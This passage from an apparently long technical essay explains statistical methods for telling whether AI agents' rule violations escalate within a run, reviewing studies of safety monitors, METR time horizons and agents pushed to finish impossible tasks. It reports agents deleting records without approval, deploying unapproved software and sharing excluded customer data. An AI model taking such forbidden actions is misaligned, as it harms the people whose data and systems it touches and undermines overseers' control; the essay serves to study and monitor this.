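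They found that abrupt drift sharply raised the hazard, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Cumulative drift appeared to lower it, and they suggested that models adapt to gradual changes in a conversation. They obtained both results from a Cox model, a hazard regression that leaves the baseline hazard unspecified, and from accelerated failure time models, in which covariates stretch or shrink the time to failure. In the accelerated failure time models, cumulative drift made conversations last 1.4 to 2.6 times as long.

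The result on abrupt drift is hard to interpret because the user's messages came from eight fixed templates. Moving from "Are you sure?" to a confident statement of a wrong answer changes the meaning a lot, but it also puts more pressure on the model. The measure may therefore mostly reflect which template came next.

The protective effect is doubtful. A conversation that stays correct for longer has more turns to accumulate drift. The Cox model largely avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn. The failure-time models use totals for each conversation, and if those totals stop at the first wrong answer, a high total is a result of lasting longer rather than a cause of it. One of these models has a prediction error of exactly zero at turn 8, so either its covariates reveal the outcome or the score leaves out the conversations that stayed correct.

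The paper also contradicts its own claim that models adapt. It describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations. This description may mislabel groups that were based on predicted risk, but the claim remains unproven.

Li and colleagues also turned a failure-time model into a monitor that estimates the risk of a wrong answer within the next two turns. In 140 test conversations, it warned before 76% of failures, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that stayed correct. Most warnings were correct because 63% of the conversations failed. If only 2% of an agent's runs contained a violation and the monitor had the same detection and false alarm rates, about one in thirteen flagged runs would contain a violation.

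## Estimating whether violations follow one another

The regression for first violations discards the rest of a run after the first violation, but estimating whether violations follow one another requires that data. Medical statisticians use recurrent-event models for events that can happen to a patient repeatedly, such as heart attacks, and these models also work for agent logs.

### One run with three violations

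Suppose the office agent works for 400 steps and deletes something without approval at steps 120, 135 and 300. The run becomes four rows, one for each stretch that ends in a violation and one for the clean stretch at the end.

| After step | Up to step | Violation at the last step | Earlier violations | Length of the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | Yes | 0 | 120 |
| 120 | 135 | Yes | 1 | 15 |
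| 135 | 300 | Yes | 2 | 165 |
| 300 | 400 | No | 3 | 100 |

The last row is censored because the run ended before a fourth violation. The analyst should leave out steps at which the agent had no opportunity to commit a violation. If the agent had no permission to delete files between steps 200 and 240, the third row would become two, covering steps 136 to 200 and 241 to 300. *Modelling recurrent events*, a study of malaria, similarly removes the time during which treatment protected a patient. If a covariate such as context length changes at every step, the analyst needs one row per step.

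### What each model assumes

The most common recurrent-event model comes from Andersen and Gill, who extended the Cox model to repeated events. As Ozga, Kieser and Rauch (2018), in *A systematic comparison of recurrent event models for application to composite endpoints*, explain, its basic form assumes that earlier events make no difference to the current risk. It therefore assumes that there is no escalation. To test for escalation, the analyst adds the number of earlier violations, N, as a covariate:

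h(t) = h₀(t) exp(βx + γN)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, x is the other covariates, and e^γ is the factor by which each earlier violation multiplies the hazard. If e^γ is 1.5, an agent with three earlier violations has 3.4 times the hazard of one with none. But the hazard may not keep rising with each violation. In the escalating version of the office example, it jumps 25-fold after the first violation and then stays constant, so a yes-or-no covariate for any earlier violation would fit better. If the effect fades, the covariate can cover only a recent period. *Accounting for individual differences and timing of events*, a study of heroin users, recorded whether a person had a criminal conviction in the last 30 days.

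About half of the 301 medical papers reviewed in *Systematic review of methods used in prediction models with recurrent event data* used the Andersen–Gill model, usually with robust standard errors. Robust standard errors widen the margins of error to allow for related events in the same patient, but they do not measure how strongly those events are related. A study can therefore use them without estimating escalation.

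Including past violations as a covariate in a regression can distort the estimated effects of other covariates. Suppose a stricter instruction halves the office agent's hazard before the first violation, from 0.002 to 0.001, but the hazard afterwards is 0.05 with or without it. In 400-step runs, the instruction cuts the expected number of violations from 6.8 to 3.8. But a regression with a flat baseline, a covariate for any earlier violation and a single coefficient for the instruction would estimate that the instruction lowers the hazard by only about 6%. This is because most violations come after the first, when the instruction has no effect, and the benefit of avoiding a first violation is absorbed by the history covariate. To measure the instruction's total effect, the analyst should leave out the history covariate.

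The Prentice–Williams–Peterson model has a separate baseline hazard for each successive violation. A run counts as at risk of a second violation only after it has had a first. The model doesn't assume any relationship between the baselines, so the hazard could jump after the first violation and fall after the second. The analyst has to estimate the baselines and compare them, because the model gives no single figure for escalation. There may be very little data for the later baselines. Under constant hazard, a hundred 400-step runs of the office agent would contain about 55 first violations, 19 second ones and 5 third ones.

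This model has two versions. The total-time version measures time from the start of the run, which suits a hazard that depends on how full the context is. The gap-time version restarts the clock after every violation, which suits an effect that fades, as in the office agent's self-exciting process. *Modelling recurrent events* left out the gap-time version because earlier studies reported biased estimates from it.

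A gap-time analysis must include the censored stretches. If the office agent has a constant hazard of 0.002, the average wait for a violation is 500 steps, whether or not one has already happened. In 400-step runs, however, the first violations that occur come at step 174 on average, and the second ones come 124 steps after the first. Averaging only these completed gaps makes violations seem to speed up, because a second violation has less of the run left to occur in, so only short gaps get recorded.

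A shared-frailty model gives each run its own multiplier on the hazard, with an average of 1 and a variance of φ. It assumes that violations have no effect on each other and that some runs are simply riskier throughout. If the multipliers follow a gamma distribution, the expected multiplier of a run with k violations so far is

(1 + φk)/(1 + φΛ)

where Λ is the number of violations an average run would have had by then. With φ = 1 and 200 steps at a hazard of 0.002, Λ is 0.4. The expected multiplier is 0.71 for a clean run and 1.43 for a run with one violation. The hazard looks twice as high after a violation, although the violation changed nothing. A regression can include both frailty and past violations, but whether the remaining effect of past violations is causal is a separate question.

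### Road tests of self-driving cars

The closest precedent for AI systems is a study of self-driving cars, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021). California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every disengagement, when a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. A disengagement is neither a crash nor a rule violation. The study analysed two years of reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, covering 479 disengagements by 482 cars over about 4.3 million miles.

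They modelled each car's rate of disengagements as a baseline that could change over the two years, multiplied by the miles the car drove. They then added a frailty term to test whether some cars were more prone to disengagements than others from the same company. The term's estimated variance was essentially zero for three companies and 0.02 for Zoox, and none of the tests was close to significant.

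Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed the same data by company and month. Under a Poisson model, the continuous-time counterpart of constant hazard, the variance of a count equals its mean. They estimated how far the actual variance exceeded the mean and widened the standard errors to match.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Variance relative to Poisson | Monthly change in rate |
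|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2% (not significant) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +1% (not significant) |

Hong and colleagues had concluded that Waymo's rate was falling. After the correction, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish its trend from zero.

The extra variance for Waymo and Pony AI could mean that one disengagement leads to another, but Pan and colleagues suggest it could also come from changes in the fleet and in the mix of routes. Such changes could affect many cars in the same month, and a frailty term for each car would largely miss them. For Pony AI, the trend line may also fit badly. Two cars with very low mileage accounted for all of the company's events in the first 200 days, which produced a very high early rate that then fell steeply.

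Neither analysis tested whether a disengagement raises the chance of another. The reports identify each car and the date of each event, so a researcher could add a covariate for whether the car had a disengagement in the previous week. But they give mileage only by month. If a car drove all of a month's miles in three days, its disengagements would appear to cluster even at a constant rate per mile. Researchers therefore need to record exposure on a finer time scale than the effect they are studying.

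Agent logs can easily meet this requirement because they record every step. Pan and colleagues say the same models would work for agents if logs recorded interruptive events, such as making an unsafe tool call or leaving a sandbox, using a definition fixed in advance. The logs would also need to include exposure, measured in tool calls or task-hours, along with the model version, the documents available to the agent, its memory and the policy checks on its actions. Pan and colleagues add that no repository of field data yet combines failures with this information.

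### Fitting a Markov chain

The two-state chain for the office agent is easy to estimate by counting. In a hundred 100-step runs of the escalating version, the expected counts are roughly:

| State before the step | Steps | Violations | Estimated hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,070 | 18 | 0.002 |
| Violated | 930 | 47 | 0.051 |

The hazard is about 25 times as high in the violated state, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 44. Under a constant hazard, only 2 violations would be expected in those 930 steps, so even this modest sample is enough to detect escalation this strong. The interval assumes that all runs share the same two hazards. If the hazards may differ between runs, the analyst should resample whole runs.

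A chain with more states needs a count for every pair of states. Some pairs will never occur in the data, and a plain estimate would treat those moves as impossible. Smoothing avoids this by adding a small number α to every count:

Pr(i → j) = (cᵢⱼ + α)/(cᵢ + αK)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state i to state j, cᵢ is the total number of moves out of i, and K is the number of possible destinations. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, whose pipeline for fitting such chains is called TraceToChain, uses α = 1. That is too much for rare violations. With 2 violations in 1,000 steps and five possible destinations, it raises the estimated hazard from 0.002 to 0.003. With no violations at all, it gives 0.001. An α well below 1 does less harm.

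The chain assumes that only the current state matters. To test this, TraceToChain fits a second chain in which the next move depends on the last two states, and compares the two by the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted model. The model with the lower AIC is preferred, so the longer memory has to improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. This comparison detected the longer memory in the paper's 15 simulated datasets. It is less suited to an effect that fades over 20 steps, because a model with two steps of memory can capture little of it. Adding the number of steps since the last violation as a covariate would be a better test.

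The remaining check is whether the chain predicts runs it was not fitted to. For each of seven agent designs, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* simulated 400 runs, fitted a chain to 200 and compared its predictions with the other 200. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was off by at most 5.3 percentage points.

The test conditions were ideal because a Markov chain had generated the runs, with some noise added. The test shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists but, as the paper acknowledges, not that real agent runs behave like a Markov chain. The measured outcome was task success. An analyst studying violations would need to compare other quantities in the held-out runs, such as the number of violations per run and the gaps between them.

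### SafetyDrift

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, fitted a Markov chain to safety violations. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, producing 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps. They tracked the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. They used twelve rules to turn these into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent that reads a sensitive file is at the mild level or higher. If it then sends an email, which can't be undone, it reaches the violated level.

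The pooled results look odd because agents at the mild level were more likely to have a violation within five steps (46.3%) than agents at the critical level (29.5%). At each step, 13% of agents at the mild level moved straight to a violation, compared with 7% at the critical level.

| Task type | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
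| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Under 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Under 5% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that higher risk levels go with a higher chance of violation within each task type. Pooling the task types reverses this relationship, an example of Simpson's paradox, so an operator who relied on the pooled chain would watch the wrong runs. The order reverses because mild states occurred mostly in tasks where violations were very common, while critical states were spread across all four types.

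The task type also explains most of the success of the monitor that Dhodapkar and Pishori built from these chains. On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations and raised a false alarm in 11.8% of the safe runs. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flags only communication and data-handling tasks, before they start, would catch 180 of the 186 runs with a violation (97%) and raise a false alarm in 20 of the 171 without one (12%).

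Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from their model's design, in which an agent's data exposure and tool level can never go down, every level eventually leads to a violation, and there is no state for a finished task. The modelled agent therefore keeps working until it breaks a rule, whereas 171 of the real runs ended without a violation. If each step at the critical level carried a 7% chance of a violation and a 10% chance of finishing, 41% of runs that reached that level would end in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that real agents finish and stop, and recommend using the chance of a violation within the expected length of the task.

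The violation rates are uncertain because the labels did not account for the content of messages. Rules labelled 85% of steps based on the tool and the sensitivity of the file, and a judge model labelled the rest. An agent that read customer records and emailed a properly anonymised summary would still be recorded as leaking data. Many of the communication tasks required both reading and sending, so the 100% violation rate may include many runs where the agent did nothing wrong.

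SafetyDrift also cannot show whether one violation leads to another, because its chain stops at the first. The rise in risk from safe to mild partly follows from how the states are defined, since an agent cannot leak sensitive data before it has read any. Reading a sensitive file creates an opportunity for a violation without necessarily making the agent more willing to commit one.

A one-step chain also fits these data imperfectly. It predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a two-step chain, and a formal test rejected the one-step assumption. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the simpler chain because the monitor performed identically with either. The two-step chain may predict better partly because the data mix different types of task, and an agent's previous risk level gives a clue to which type it is doing.

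### Fitting a self-exciting process

To fit a self-exciting process, an analyst looks for the values of the baseline μ, the jump J and the fading factor d that make the recorded violations most likely. The log-likelihood of a run is

ln L = Σ ln hₜ (over steps with a violation) + Σ ln(1 − hₜ) (over clean steps)

When hazards are small, the second sum is approximately the negative of the total hazard over the run. A model therefore scores well if its hazard is high when violations happen and low the rest of the time.

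The run with violations at steps 120, 135 and 300 is only about 1.3 times as likely under the earlier fading model (μ = 0.002, J = 0.06, d = 0.9) as under a constant hazard of 0.002, which is almost no evidence either way. In the fading model, the hazard at step 135 is 0.0157, about eight times the baseline, because the effect of the violation at step 120 has not fully faded. This raises the log-likelihood by about 2.1. But each of the three violations also adds 0.6 to the total hazard over the following steps, which lowers the log-likelihood by 1.8.

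An analyst has to multiply the likelihoods of many runs to reach a conclusion. The self-exciting model has three parameters and the constant-hazard model has one, so AIC favours the self-exciting model only if it improves the combined log-likelihood by more than 2.

The number of violations needed depends mainly on the branching ratio, the average number of further violations that each one triggers. With a ratio of 0.6, a hundred 100-step runs of the office agent would contain about 43 violations, and 25 of them would come after an earlier violation in the same run. Under constant hazard, only 2 would, so these runs would be enough to tell the models apart. With a ratio of 0.1 and the same rate of fading, 4 violations would come after an earlier one, instead of 2. Detecting that difference reliably would take at least 500 runs, with about 110 violations. *On goodness-of-fit testing for self-exciting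 point processes* (2024) likewise found in simulations that tests detect self-excitation more often when the branching ratio is higher.

More events are needed when bursts overlap. *A new method for augmenting short time series* simulated series of 30 events with a branching ratio of 0.57, in which a new burst often began soon after the last one. One series was often too short to choose confidently between the models, but ten together were enough. The paper then applied the method to records of pain events from 39 patients with sickle cell disease. Taken one at a time, 28 of the records favoured a constant rate. When the researchers combined each record with similar ones, 36 favoured self-excitation.

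That result also shows how duplicate records can mislead. The estimated effect of a pain event lasted between 30 seconds and 6 minutes, although the researchers had asked patients to report their pain once a day. The estimate may have reflected several entries about the same pain, much as it would reflect an agent's repeated attempts at one deletion. Combining records also assumes that they share one baseline hazard. If they don't, the differences between them will look like self-excitation.

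Outside conditions can also produce bursts of violations. For example, if the office's approval system goes down for 30 steps and the agent keeps deleting files without waiting for approval, the violations cluster because of the outage, even though none of them led to another. *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes* (2025) reports that such outside bursts are harder to distinguish from self-excitation in tests when the bursts overlap. Recording outages and similar conditions as covariates helps distinguish the two.

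Even when escalation is clear, a small sample may not show how long it lasts. A large jump that fades quickly and a small jump that fades slowly can have the same branching ratio and fit the data almost equally well. The ratio is therefore easier to estimate than J or d separately. Estimating how many steps to watch an agent after a violation takes more data than estimating how many further violations to expect.

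Researchers have already fitted a related model to an AI system, though to perception errors rather than rule violations. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which errors were injected into three modules of a self-driving car, two for detecting objects and one for locating the car. In the model, an error in one module could raise the error rate in the others, and this model fitted better than models that treated the modules as independent.

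### Choosing a method

*Comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of recurrent adverse events* recommends models based only on counts when events are frequent and do not affect one another. Whether an agent's violations affect one another needs to be tested, so the exact step of each violation is worth recording whenever possible.

| Available data | Suitable method | Result |
|---|---|---|
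| Only the number of violations in each run | Comparison of the variance with the mean | Whether violations cluster, but not why |
| The step of every violation, in runs from varied tasks or models | Andersen–Gill model with past violations as a covariate, plus shared frailty | How much higher the hazard is after a violation |
| Many runs with at least two violations | Prentice–Williams–Peterson model, limited to the first two or three violations | How the hazard changes from one violation to the next |
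| Many violations followed by long stretches of the run | Gap-time model | How the hazard changes with the number of steps since a violation |
| A risk level or other state for every step | Markov chain, fitted separately to each task type | The chance of a violation within a given number of steps |
| Dozens of violations if escalation is strong, or hundreds if it is weak, from similar runs | Self-exciting process | The branching ratio and, with enough data, how fast the effect fades |

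## Telling escalation from differences between tasks

Suppose the office agent works on many jobs. In 90% of them, its chance of deleting something without approval is 0.0005 at every step. In the other 10%, perhaps because the manager rarely answers requests, the chance is 0.02. The average hazard is 0.00245. No violation affects any later step, so there is no escalation.

The pooled logs will still suggest escalation. The risky jobs account for 0.1 × 0.02 / 0.00245, or 82%, of the violations at any given step, so a violation is strong evidence that the job is a risky one. The chance of another violation at the next step is

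(0.9 × 0.0005² + 0.1 × 0.02²) / 0.00245 = 0.0164

which is 6.7 times the average. Comparing with clean runs makes the effect look larger still. At step 101, runs with an earlier violation have an average hazard of 0.0134, about 17 times the 0.0008 of runs without one.

The hazard of a first violation appears to fall from 0.00245 at the start to 0.0008 after 100 steps, because by then 87% of the risky runs have had their first violation and left the sample, compared with 5% of the others. About 13% of runs have a violation within 100 steps and 26% within 400. A Weibull curve through those two points has a shape parameter of 0.56, which an analyst would normally read as a falling hazard.

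Mixing jobs with different risks therefore makes the hazard appear to escalate for repeated violations and decline for first ones. Real escalation after a first violation would not change the hazard of that first violation. Finding both patterns in pooled logs suggests a mixture, although a true decline combined with true escalation would look the same.

### Accidents in factories

Statisticians first met this problem in records of disease and factory accidents. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, asked why some workers had several accidents and most had none. Besides chance, they considered that an accident might change a worker's later risk, or that workers might differ in risk from the start.

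One of their datasets covered 648 women who made explosive shells for five weeks. The table compares the number of women with each accident count to the predictions of three models. The formula for the last column is rough, and Greenwood and Yule objected that it also lowers the risk of everyone who has not had an accident.

| Accidents | Women | Equal and constant risk | Unequal risk from the start | First accident raises later risk |
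|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 | 452 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 | 117 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 | 56 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

The model with equal and constant risk fits the counts badly, but both of the other models pass the usual test of fit, so the counts show that accidents cluster but not why.

Escalation and differences between tasks sometimes predict practically the same counts. One example is the earlier version of the office agent whose hazard permanently rises by 0.005 with every violation. A mixture of runs with constant but unequal hazards can produce the same distribution of counts over 400 steps if the hazards follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.0064 and the right spread. The two then differ only in when violations occur, with the escalating agent averaging 0.26 violations in its first 100 steps and the mixture averaging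 0.64.

According to Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, researchers tried to determine from accident counts whether one accident makes another more likely (true contagion) or only appears to (false contagion). He reports that they failed, and that Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness. 2. True or False Contagion*, showed that answering the question requires a history of events for each person.

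### True and spurious state dependence

Heckman studied employment. Women who have worked before are more likely to work later, either because working changes their skills, wages or preferences, or only because some women were always more likely to work, for reasons the data do not record. Heckman called the first case true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence.

Heckman explained the difference with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back, and a red ball means that the event happens. If the urns hold different mixes of red and black balls, a person's past draws help predict the next one only because they reveal the mix in that person's urn. If all the urns start with the same mix and each red draw adds more red balls, drawing red raises the person's chance of drawing red again.

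In another version, someone swaps part of each urn's contents at random after every draw, regardless of the result. Recent draws then predict the next draw better than older ones do, although the result of a draw still has no effect on later draws. An agent's run can work like this when it passes through phases with different risks, such as reading files and then deleting them.

If a regression gives everyone the same intercept, lasting differences between people can look like effects of past experience. Heckman's remedy was to give each person a separate intercept. Among married women past their childbearing years, he found that past work still affected later work after he allowed for these differences, but estimates with poor controls greatly overstated the effect. The unrecorded differences also faded over time, which a fixed intercept for each person would not have captured.

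Even complete histories may not show whether risk escalates within runs or differs between tasks. Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and nine black ones, and each draw adds a ball of the same colour as the one drawn. The resulting sequences have exactly the same probabilities as sequences each drawn from its own urn with a fixed share of red, if that share varies between urns according to a particular beta distribution. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/10 × 2/11, or 1.8%, in both cases. An agent would behave like the first urn if each violation made another more likely and each request for approval made the next request more likely. With one run per task, no amount of data could distinguish that agent from one whose hazard is constant within each task but varies between tasks. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and Neyman used the term when discussing this kind of problem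 in *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies*.

### The dispute over time horizons

The same confusion affected research on whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. A run can fail only once, so the confusion there was about the apparent decline in first events.

In 2025, Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard and hence a half-life. Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January 2026 and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which suggested a falling hazard. Ord accepted this conclusion in February because the shape was significantly below 1 in every case. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a two-parameter curve will always fit at least as well as a one-parameter curve.

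Ord also noticed that newer models had improved almost entirely through a lower hazard at all times, with little change in shape. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5's shape to be closer to the human value, because the model had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. Its estimated shape was instead similar to that of other models.

A shape estimate significantly below 1 does not rule out a mixture of tasks, as in the office example, where the estimate was 0.56. More data would only make the same misleading estimate more precise. Ord's 2025 paper mentioned in a footnote that averaging tasks with different constant hazards would make the combined hazard appear to fall.

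In November 2026, Zhao proved how little these curves can show. METR's method assumes that an agent completes a task of human length t with probability

S(t) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success declines. The case β = 1 is easy to check by hand. Suppose every task has a constant hazard λ, so the agent succeeds with probability e^(−λt), and λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging over tasks gives exactly 1/(1 + t/h). The curve's own hazard falls with t, although no task's hazard does.

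Zhao then allowed the hazard within each task to rise or fall. In this model, an agent completes a task with probability exp[−Z(t/s)^k], where Z is the task's difficulty, s sets the time scale, and k is the Weibull shape within a task. Zhao showed that some distribution of difficulty reproduces METR's curve whenever k is at least β, and none does when k is smaller. Varying difficulty flattens the pooled curve, so the curves within tasks can be steeper than it but not flatter. If β is 0.8, the hazard within tasks could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2). Similarly, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6.

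METR's published horizons allow a quick check of whether the hazard could be constant. In this formula, the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. A ratio of a quarter or less therefore means β is at most 1 and a constant hazard remains possible. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly one twelfth, which is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard.

### What repeated runs add

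Running the same task more than once makes it possible to tell escalation from differences between tasks. If two runs of a task are independent, both succeed with probability exp[−2Z(t/s)^k], which is also the probability that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. The task length at which both runs succeed with 50% probability is therefore the ordinary 50% horizon divided by 2^(1/k), a factor that depends only on k.

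| Hazard within a task | k | 50% horizon, one run | 50% horizon, both of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 120 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Rising | 2 | 120 minutes | 85 minutes |

If runs of the same task usually have the same outcome, requiring two successes is only slightly stricter than requiring one. Matching outcomes also mean that tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so if the pooled curve slopes gently, the curves for individual tasks must be much steeper.

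Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and share most of them. The method estimates 1/k, which is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a rising hazard and above 1 for a falling one. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 1, so Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard. For GPT-5 in the older release, the estimate was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.54.

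That GPT-5 estimate used only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together may agree due to a shared server fault, which would make the hazard appear to rise. With the same restriction, the intervals for all five frontier models in the older release were below 1. In the newer release, only five of the ten frontier models had enough data, and three of their intervals were below 1. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 just included 1, the value for a constant hazard.

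The evidence for a rising hazard assumes that task difficulty has the same distribution at every length, that METR's formula describes the pooled curve, and that the decision to repeat a task did not depend on how hard it was. The evidence also depends on the source of the human times. When Zhao kept only tasks in the newer release that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten intervals lay entirely below 1. An independent analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that requiring four successes shortened the horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, whereas a constant hazard predicts 4. But both analyses used METR's data, so they are not separate confirmations.

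Even if all these assumptions hold, the result has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they work, for example because errors accumulate. Or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the start. METR's data contain each task at only one length, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right. Zhao recommends running the same task repeatedly and stopping the runs at several different points.

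An operator could do this for rule violations, using 100-step and 200-step versions of the same jobs. If each job has a constant hazard, a 200-step run should be as likely to stay clean as two independent 100-step runs of the same job are to both stay clean. In the 90–10 mixture, that chance is 81.6%. Multiplying the overall share of clean 100-step runs by itself would give only 75.6%, because that calculation ignores differences between jobs. If fewer than 81.6% of the 200-step runs stayed clean, that would suggest that the hazard rises during a run. This test requires no assumption about how hazards vary between jobs. Like other comparisons of run lengths, it cannot detect escalation after a first violation.

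### Remedies for repeated violations

Heckman's separate intercepts are the simplest way to control for differences between tasks and models when estimating escalation. They work well when every task has many violations, but agent logs rarely meet that condition, and tasks with no violations contribute nothing to the estimate. The intercepts also don't account for differences in risk between runs of the same task, which may arise, for instance, because the agent chose a careless plan in one of them.

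A frailty term estimates how widely hazards vary between tasks instead of giving each task its own intercept, so it needs fewer violations. The estimate depends on the assumed distribution of hazards and on how the hazard changes over a run. The urn example shows that, with a single run per task, the same data can be evidence for or against escalation depending on the assumption about the hazard.

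Repeated runs of the same task reduce this dependence on assumptions. In the 90–10 mixture, after a violation in one run, the expected hazard is 0.0164 both at the next step and in a separate run of the same task. In the escalating version of the office agent, the hazard would be 0.05 in the same run but still 0.002 at the start of another. An analyst can therefore tell escalation from differences between tasks by comparing the hazard later in the same run with the hazard in a separate run. The comparison fails if the agent keeps notes between runs, because a violation in one could then affect the other. It also doesn't account for differences that arise within one run, such as the choice of plan.

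An analyst can test for clustering within a run by moving its violations to randomly chosen opportunities many times and checking whether the real ones are unusually close together in comparison. The earlier run had violations at steps 120, 135 and 300. If every step was an opportunity, three randomly placed violations would include two at most 15 steps apart 21% of the time, so the 15-step gap in that run is not unusual. The test only works on runs with at least two violations.

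The choice of measure also matters. If the hazard jumps permanently after the first violation, later violations are spread evenly over the rest of the run, and the clearest sign of escalation is a long stretch without violations at the start. In a 400-step run with 12 randomly placed violations, the first would come at about step 31 on average, compared with around step 160 in the escalating version of the office example.

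Under shuffling, anything that changes the hazard during a run, such as context drift or a phase with many deletions, also shows up as clustering. Shuffling violations only within blocks of, say, 50 steps preserves slow changes, but the test then misses any escalation that lasts longer than a block.

Comparisons within short runs have a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose a run has 20 opportunities and 2 violations in random positions. After a violation, the chance of a violation at the next opportunity is 1/19, because only 1 of the other 19 opportunities has one. After a clean opportunity, the chance is 2/19. The violation appears to lower the risk by 1/19, or 5.3 percentage points, although it had no effect. In a run of T opportunities, the difference is always −1/(T − 1), however many violations there are. A regression with a separate intercept for each run has this bias, so it can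 miss weak escalation. A shuffling test accounts for the bias because the shuffled runs have it too.

### Do off-plan tool calls lead to more?

*Capable but Unreliable*, from February 2026, reports that one off-plan tool call raises the chance that the next is also off-plan by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. A call counted as off-plan if at most half of the successful runs by other model families had used that tool on the same task. Such calls are at most minor deviations, not rule violations. The data came from 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks up to three times, using tools for email, spreadsheets, online shops and other software.

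The analysis covered 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls from 515 combinations of model and task in which some runs succeeded and others failed. The regression gave each run its own intercept, so the 22.7 points cannot come from lasting differences between tasks, models or runs. With roughly 23 pairs per run, the short-run bias would make the estimate about 5 points too low.

But a separate intercept does not account for phases within a run. An agent that reads ten files in a row with an unusual tool makes ten consecutive off-plan calls, perhaps because of a single decision. Agents in this dataset also retried the same tool after about 47% of errors. Both patterns would produce a positive estimate even if no off-plan call influenced a later choice, and their effect could easily be larger than the short-run bias. Counting consecutive calls to the same tool as one would show how much of the 22.7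 points remains without these repeats. Because each model usually made three attempts at a task, a researcher could also compare calls at the same position in different runs.

Even if the whole effect were causal, it would be brief. An off-plan call would lead to about 0.29 extra off-plan calls in total (0.227 + 0.227² + 0.227³ + …).

The study also included a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in one group after an event, here a run's first off-plan call, with the change in another group over the same period. The estimated effect was 0.039 and not statistically significant (p = 0.36). Runs that went off-plan earlier were no more likely to fail.

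This analysis assumes that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the event, but they failed the check for this. Runs that deviated early were already following the usual plan less closely before their first off-plan call. *Capable but Unreliable* interprets this as gradual drift that had already begun. Pre-existing differences between runs would produce the same pattern, and the way the score is calculated might too. The score compares the set of tools used so far with the usual set, so a run that has made only three calls will score low because it has not yet needed most of the tools. The null result is therefore poor evidence against an effect of early deviations, and it does not support one either.

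Successful runs ended up closer to the usual set of tools than failed runs of the same model on the same task, but the gap was not significant until three quarters of the way through. An agent that is already failing may try unusual tools to recover, so the off-plan calls may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause.

The study estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the plan at the three-quarter point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but it did not test this by restarting any runs. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would follow the plan as closely as successful runs do. If they instead succeeded about 49% of the time, as runs did across the 515 combinations, the gain would be roughly 4 or 5 points rather than 8.8. An operator would also have to know which tasks have mixed outcomes, because in 65% of all combinations every run failed and a restart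 would probably not have helped.

### Impossible tasks and pressure to finish

Two November 2026 studies of rule violations show what a shared cause can look like in agent logs. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee and colleagues gave agents three tasks that could not be completed without breaking a rule. The retention task required shrinking a record store below a limit, which was impossible without deleting records under a legal hold. The release task required deploying software before a manager had approved it. The sharing task required sending a partner a customer list that included people a privacy policy excluded. In some runs, the researchers also instructed the agent to finish and sent up to six reminders when it tried to stop.

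| Models and task | Runs with a violation, no added pressure | With added pressure |
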